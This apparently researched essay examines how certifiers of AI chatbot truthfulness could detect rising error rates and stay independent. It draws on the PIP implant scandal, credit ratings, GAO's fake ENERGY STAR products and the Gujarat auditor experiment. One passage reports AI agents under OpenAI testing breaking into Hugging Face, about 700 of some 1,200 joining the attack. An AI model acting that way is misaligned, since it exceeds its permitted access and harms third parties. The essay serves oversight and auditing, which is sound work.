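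Changes take longer to detect when they are small or when the certified rate is low. With 200 answers a week, a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about six and a half weeks to set off the alarm. For a chatbot certified at 0.5 per cent, an alarm set at four falsehoods in a week goes off by mistake about once a year and takes seven weeks to detect a doubling of the rate.

An alarm can also mean that the certified rate was slightly too low from the start. If the 2 per cent figure came from 5,000 answers, the true rate could have been 2.4 per cent all along, and the alarm would then sound about once in 18 weeks even though nothing had changed. So the investigation should begin with the false answers. If most of them concern one subject, the law may have changed or tenants may be asking new questions. If they are spread across every subject, the certifier can put the same questions to the last certified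 version. If that version answers them correctly, the update is the likely cause.

### Errors by the checker

Human checkers are expensive, so a certifier will want an AI system to do most of the checking. Suppose this system catches 80 per cent of false answers but also flags 3 per cent of true ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers from the housing chatbot are false, the system flags 16 of them, along with 29 true answers. A certifier who simply counted the 45 flags would estimate a falsehood rate of 4.5 per cent, more than twice the real rate of 2 per cent. If the real rate doubled, the number of flags would rise only to 61, an increase of about a third.

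If people check every flagged answer, they remove the 29 mistaken flags, and the number of confirmed falsehoods doubles from 16 to 32 when the real rate doubles. Screening 800 answers a week would leave about 36 flags, or 12 hours of checking. With an alarm at 21 confirmed falsehoods, the certifier would catch the doubling in about 1.2 weeks on average, with a false alarm about once in 46 weeks. Checking 200 answers by hand takes more than five times as many hours and detects the doubling half as fast.

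The checker's misses are harder to deal with. About 4 in every 1,000 answers that pass the automatic check are still false. The certifier has to check a large sample of passed answers by hand to estimate that figure, perhaps once or twice a year. The misses are also unlikely to be random. A checker that relies on the same out-of-date leaflet as the chatbot will approve the answers that the leaflet gets wrong. If the certifier replaces its checker, the measured rate may jump although the chatbot hasn't changed, so the certifier should first run the new checker on old answers.

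Human markers make mistakes too. If two housing advisers mark the same 200 answers and disagree on six, their disagreements outnumber the four falsehoods the certifier expects to find. The certifier needs a third adviser to settle these cases, and should record how often they arise.

### Falsehoods that nobody reports

Counting users' complaints would be far cheaper than sampling, but a rise in complaints would be hard to interpret. Suppose the housing chatbot gives 200 false answers a month, users notice one in ten, and one in five of those users complains. The council then receives four complaints a month. If the falsehood rate doubles, it receives eight, but a newspaper article about the chatbot could cause the same increase.

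Complaints also miss some of the worst errors. If the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she can't get help with her rent, she may never apply, and so never learn that the answer was false. Evans and colleagues favour judging AI systems by what they state rather than by the harm that follows, partly because people can suffer from a deception without realising that it happened. Although complaints can't show that a system is doing well, they are still worth collecting, because one well-documented complaint can reveal an error that a random sample would take months to find.

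### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while holding a valid European certificate. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants. The certifier, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, first approved PIP's quality system in 1997, and PIP began using the unapproved gel in October 2002, according to the French criminal investigation. TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's approvals several times after that, most recently in May 2009. French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010.

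The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* reports that the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never ordered an inspection of the implants and, according to the German case file, never inspected PIP's business records.

French courts found that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP's records showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants. PIP had removed its purchases of the industrial gel from its database but had not falsified the figures for the approved one. Anyone who compared gel purchases with implant production would have seen that something was wrong. PIP's staff hid the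 industrial gel only when they knew that an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed them. But Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP also falsified invoices for the approved gel. If so, the discrepancy would have been harder to find.

According to the certifier's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the regulations required TÜV Rheinland to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products, and PIP systematically concealed the evidence. The criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. It suspended PIP's certificates when the fraud came to light in late March 2010, too late to protect people who already had implants.

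Courts disagreed for years about whether a certifier should have done more. In Germany, a patient named Elisabeth Schmitt lost twice. The appeal court held that certification exists to let a manufacturer sell its products, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. Hundreds of women would therefore have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

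Schmitt's case then reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that EU law did not generally require a certifier to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a certifier that had evidence of a problem had to take all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate should stand. The Court also held that the certifier's work is meant to protect patients.

The law firm Jones Day (2019) explains that France's Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 decision because the auditors had said they checked the raw-material records, and so should have investigated further. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV Rheinland liable. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, about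 €40 million in total. Three months later a Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland at fault, but Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court limited this liability to the period from September 2006.

In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the dates and damages back to another court. The Aix-en-Provence judges had contradicted themselves by holding the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable from April 2001, before the fraud began. In January 2026, according to EFE, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, the first final compensation after years of provisional payments.

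### Unannounced audits since PIP

EU law had allowed unannounced visits since 1993, but when the European Commission issued guidance on them in September 2013, it noted that no established practice existed. BSI's *How do unannounced audits affect my company?* dates the requirement for regular unannounced audits from the first half of 2014. The EU's medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), made these audits compulsory. As the Johner Institute quotes it, the regulation requires certifiers to carry out random unannounced audits at least once every five years. Certifiers must also check that sampled devices match the approved file. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so under these rules the company would have had at least one unannounced audit in that time.

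The Commission now wants to relax the rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that certifiers would make unannounced visits only when they have a specific reason. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, most certificates would also lose their five-year limit, and the EU is expected to adopt the changes in the second quarter of 2027. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that certifiers could then concentrate on risky products, firms with poor records and warning signs from the market.

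That is a sensible use of inspectors' time if the warning signs are reliable, but in PIP's case they probably weren't. TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that, according to the health authorities' own report, PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' from 2002 to 2007, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, a certifier who waited for patients' reports would have waited seven years. The purchase records contained a clue from 2004, but someone had to check them to find it.

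A chatbot certifier could make the same comparison. Many companies rent their language model from another firm, which bills them by the amount of text it processes. If the housing chatbot gave 10,000 answers last month and the bill for the certified model covers about 3,000, some other model probably wrote the rest. The certifier should request these bills without notice and get them directly from the model's supplier. It should also request them far more often than every five years, because a chatbot updated every ten weeks would change about 26 times in that period.

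### Monitoring duties for AI

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Where a certifier is involved, it must carry out periodic audits and may run further tests. These rules don't apply yet, so there is no record of how well providers and certifiers follow them. The history of unannounced visits suggests that certifiers may rarely run tests that are optional.

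The duties would also not cover many chatbots. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, but a chatbot that only explains the rules would probably fall outside it. Providers are also responsible for most of the monitoring, so outsiders would learn about a rising falsehood rate only if the provider looked for one and reported it.

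Regular checks are feasible. OpenAI already grades real ChatGPT conversations automatically, and Full Fact questioned five chatbots every day for ten weeks. But OpenAI is checking its own product, and Full Fact, a charity, can only publish what it finds, whereas a certifier can also withdraw a certificate.

### Why withdrawal is hard

The certifier may hesitate to use that power, because suspending a certificate costs it a customer's fees and the company will probably dispute the result. The council may also object. If its contract requires a certified chatbot, a suspension could send 10,000 questions a month to its telephone line. At six minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of calls, or the work of about six full-time staff. The suspension benefits tenants who would otherwise have received false answers, but they will never know this, so they won't lobby for it.

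Contracts can reduce the pressure by requiring the company to keep the last certified version ready to run, so that the council can switch back to it within a day and keep its chatbot. The certifier can also make its own decision easier by publishing its rules for suspension before it issues the certificate, so that it can decide by counting instead of arguing. The table gives sample rules for the housing chatbot.

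| Step | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 9 or more false answers in a week's sample of 200 | The certifier screens 1,000 more answers within a week and asks for the company's record of changes |
| Warning | People confirm 20 to 24 falsehoods among the 1,000 | The chatbot shows a caution on the worst subjects, and the certifier doubles its weekly sample for a month |
| Suspension | People confirm 25 or more falsehoods, or the company withholds records | A dated notice with the reason replaces the badge, and the company has eight weeks to repair the chatbot |
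| Withdrawal | No repaired version passes within eight weeks, or the company has altered its records | The certificate ends, and the company has to take the full test again |

With the automatic checker described above, people would confirm about 16 falsehoods among the 1,000 at the certified rate and about 32 if the rate had doubled. Once a review had begun, a doubled rate would lead to suspension about 91 per cent of the time. If the chatbot hasn't changed and the certified rate is right, a suspension would require two unlucky samples, which would happen about once in 40 years. If the true rate was 2.4 per cent all along, a suspension would happen about once in three years, which is a reason to test thoroughly before putting a rate on the certificate.

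The company should have a fair chance to contest the marks. If the error count is 26 and removing two would avoid suspension, the company will try to get them removed. Brundage and colleagues propose a formal procedure that lets companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The certifier could allow five working days for objections and send the disputed answers to experts who don't know how close the count is to the suspension threshold. If the chatbot makes even one dangerous error, such as giving a wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, it should stop answering questions on that subject the same day, without waiting for objections to be settled.

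When PIP was selling its implants, EU medical device law already required a certifier to restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if the maker no longer met the requirements. The response had to be proportionate to the problem, and the certifier had to inform the national authority. But the law didn't specify how thoroughly certifiers had to check for problems, so TÜV Rheinland never had to decide whether to act. If a certifier publishes its weekly sample size and results, outsiders can much more easily notice if it stops checking.

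A public register should list every certificate, including suspended and withdrawn ones, with dates and reasons. Otherwise, a company can keep the badge on its website after losing its certificate. Regen Lab's *European Court Enforces EU MDR Rules on PRP Devices* (2026), a press release about a competitor, reports that TÜV SÜD, another German certifier, withdrew the competitor's certificate and later publicly listed its blood-treatment products for still using the TÜV SÜD mark. The certifier should keep withdrawn certificates on the register permanently, so that a council choosing a supplier can see the supplier's whole certification history.

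Withdrawing a certificate also does nothing for people who have already received false answers. Many women with PIP implants faced a similar problem because there were no adequate registers of who had received which implant, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain. A chatbot company that deletes every link between a conversation and a person protects its users' privacy, but then nobody can tell a tenant, for example, that the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. The company could let users leave a phone number or email address for corrections and store it separately from the conversation. The certifier would then need only the conversation's ID number to have a correction sent, without seeing who received it.

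## Checking the certifier

Hidden tests, weekly samples and published suspension rules all depend on a certifier willing to find false answers. In most certification markets, the company being tested chooses the certifier, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. PIP and TÜV Rheinland worked on those terms, as did TRUSTe and the websites that bought its seal.

### Why leniency pays

Suppose a certifier charges £50,000 a year and finds 55 false answers in the housing chatbot's test, where the limit is 50. Several of the 55 are debatable. If the certifier fails the chatbot, the company will probably switch to another certifier, and the first may lose five years of fees, or £250,000. If it gives the company the benefit of the doubt on six answers, it keeps the fees but risks being found out later.

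Let *F* be the fees at stake, *L* the certifier's loss if somebody exposes a bad certificate, and *q* the chance of that happening. Strictness pays only when

*q* × *L* > *F*.

If exposure would cost the certifier £2 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 12.5 per cent. The actual chance may well be lower, because people whom a chatbot misleads often never find out.

Fees can bias a certifier even if its staff are honest, since they can resolve each doubtful mark in the client's favour and believe they marked it correctly. The need for access can bias it too. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers choose whether to let outsiders examine their systems, so an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about getting access to the next model.

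Developers can also shop among certifiers and show buyers only a passing result, and this works even if every certifier is honest. In the earlier example, a chatbot that should have failed had a 27 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its developer goes to five certifiers with separate tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 79 per cent.

A careless certifier sometimes loses its reputation, which is most of what it has to sell, or is punished in court. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, within a year of the bankruptcy of its client Enron. But a certifier also has a reputation among the companies that hire it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that an auditor hired by the companies it audits gains from being known as lenient. Users want a strict certifier,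 but they don't pay the fee.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had strong reputations to lose. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and their best grade is triple-A. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities and repackaged parts of those into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The banks chose and paid the agencies that rated these products. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. In a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue had doubled from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because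 of complex products like these.

The Commission's 2011 final report found that Moody's downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Its rival Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs on a single day in January 2008, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

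Inaccurate ratings don't prove that the raters were biased, because house prices fell much further than most forecasters had expected. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), given to the Commission on behalf of Moody's, says that in early 2007 the agency had believed its mortgage securities were sufficiently protected. The products were also more fragile than they looked. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) examined CDOs of this kind and found that about 75 per cent consisted of mortgages from just two years, 2005 and 2006.

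Still, several findings are hard to explain by honest error alone. The same study found that CDO slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks had picked the most generous agency. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a single agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged CDOs more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. According to Insurance Journal (2011), internal documents released by the Senate subcommittee showed that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market.

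S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $860 million in 2017, to settle claims by the US government and several states. By then the ratings were about ten years old, and both firms still lead their market. Insurance Journal reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, did little to change who pays for ratings.

Reputation was a weak restraint partly because financial rules in many countries relied on the agencies' ratings. A bank or pension fund that needed triple-A securities to satisfy a rule could use the rating whether or not it was accurate. Councils could create the same problem for truthfulness certificates. If a contract requires only "a certified chatbot", the supplier will look for the cheapest certificate, and the council's procurement staff may have no reason to object.

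### Twenty products that didn't exist

Certifiers can be lenient for reasons other than fees. The US government ran the ENERGY STAR label itself, and in 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, tested how hard it was to get. Its investigators invented four manufacturers, using little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for certification of 20 fictitious products.

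According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), officials certified 15 of the 20 fake products GAO submitted, rejected two and had not responded on three when the investigation ended. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials admitted that probably nobody had read its description, because an automated system had found the energy figures plausible. The programme also certified an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached, and it approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. Real companies found two of the fake manufacturers on the ENERGY STAR website and tried to buy their products.

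The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials checked two of these, a fan and a light bulb, with the designated outside body and rejected both. For the air cleaner, they accepted an emailed assurance. The fourth, a string of lights, got no answer. Of the 16 products that needed no outside check, officials certified 14 and rejected none.

GAO tested only the checks before certification. Officials said they also tested some products on sale, and that manufacturers reported each other's false claims. This had worked in some cases, including one against LG's refrigerators, but only after the products were on sale. According to a later GAO report, the two agencies in charge had agreed to introduce third-party testing.

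An oversight body could use GAO's method on a truthfulness certifier. It would submit a chatbot, under an invented company's name, that it had built to answer a random 3 per cent of questions wrongly. In a test of 5,000 questions, a careful certifier should find about 150 false answers, give or take 25. If the certifier reports 30, it didn't check properly, or it asked far fewer questions than it claimed.

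### The Gujarat experiment

A covert test can expose a bad certifier, but it doesn't show how to get a good one. The best evidence on how to get one comes from a randomised experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. The rules already included some safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

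Factories said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Factories outside the reform paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform changed four things:

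- The researchers, and not the factory, chose the auditor, by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

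Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced repeat visits to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat visits found 59 per cent above it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have written down numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to stand out. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

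Under the reformed system, that share fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at factories in the reformed one, so the change can't be due to better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings just under the limit, while repeat visits found 14 per cent there.

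Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the readings of a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group are capped. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders.

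The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A fixed fee achieves little if the factory can still choose a friendly auditor, and repeat checks are weak if a reputation for leniency still wins customers.

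The Gujarat study cautions that its results may not apply elsewhere. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a regulator could shut down a factory that failed, whereas a chatbot company with a voluntary certificate can leave a scheme that gives it a strict certifier. NTIA records the opposing worry that compulsory certification would favour large, established developers over newcomers. Buyers could avoid both problems by acting together. If 40 councils agreed to accept certificates only from a shared pool, each supplier could pay the same fee into the pool, and an administrator could choose the certifier by lot.

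Repeat checks would carry over well, because a second certifier can mark the same answers. If the first certifier had hidden 25 false answers among 5,000, a second certifier that re-marked a random fifth would have about a 0.4 per cent chance (0.8²⁵) of missing them all. With only three hidden, that chance would be about half, but three answers would rarely decide whether a chatbot passes. The second certifier can't tell from re-marking whether the first chose easy questions, so it should also ask some of its own.

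### Arrangements for AI in late 2026

None of the arrangements being developed for AI in the United States appears to go as far as Gujarat's. California's legislature passed SB 813 at the end of August 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill requires a state agency to certify, by January 2028, "independent verification organisations", which can test the most advanced AI models. State approval could keep out incompetent or invented verifiers, whereas ENERGY STAR failed to keep out such manufacturers in 2009. But Gujarat's regulator had also certified all its auditors. Approval will probably mean little unless the state repeats some of the verifiers' work afterwards.

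The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess companies' internal controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The objection is still reasonable, because without these definitions companies can choose their own auditors and shop around.

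The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to avoid depending on the company under examination. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, and that the model METR used belonged to the same family as the agents.

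METR's findings don't look softened, as it reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The gift was also in credits, which METR could spend only on computing for the investigation, not on salaries. But an organisation with a few dozen staff would struggle to find $400,000 for a single inquiry, so OpenAI could have limited the investigation by giving less. Using a related model is a separate weakness, because it might overlook the same things as the agents it was examining. A certifier that marks a chatbot's answers with a model from the same developer takes a similar risk.

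Brundage and colleagues go furthest towards a remedy. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and impose a waiting period on staff who move between the two. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may need a higher limit, because there are so few leading developers to audit. They list alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers or large customers, an industry levy, and a fund run by a regulator. They recommend none of these yet, for lack of evidence, and say progress is needed by the end of 2026.

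Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money when a certificate is wrong. Some of the proposal's co-authors have a stake in the outcome. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance, and others work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who fall short. Inspectors might have a different auditor redo an audit with the same access, much like Gujarat's repeat checks. To make capture harder, several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries.

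Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board's record is mixed. Its staff estimated that in about 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the overall share is probably lower, but it is still high after two decades of oversight. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million over charges that its staff had used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to revise their audit files. An auditor of auditors therefore needs to keep its tests secret, just as a certifier does.

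A certifier's independence also can't make up for a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Tests a reader can apply

A council or journalist can learn a lot about a certifier by asking these questions. A certifier that refuses to answer most of them doesn't deserve much trust.

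- Who chose the certifier? If the developer did, ask how many others it approached and whether any of them failed the system.
- Does the certifier get the same fee whether the system passes or fails, and does it get paid before the result is known?
- What share of the certifier's income comes from this developer? Above 15 per cent, ask what protects its judgement.
- Did the certifier, or a sister company, help to build the system or advise on passing the test?
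- Who repeats the certifier's work without warning, how often, and where are the results?
- Has anyone submitted a deliberately faulty system, and did the certifier catch it?
- Do certified systems cluster just under the limit? If the limit is 50 false answers and most certified systems have between 40 and 50, developers may simply have stopped improving once they could pass. But the same pattern gave away Gujarat's auditors, so ask for repeat checks.
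- How many applicants failed last year, and how many certificates has the certifier suspended or withdrawn? Low numbers are a bad sign, though TRUSTe rejected some applicants and still certified dubious sites.
- Who can claim compensation if the certificate was careless, and could the certifier afford to pay?
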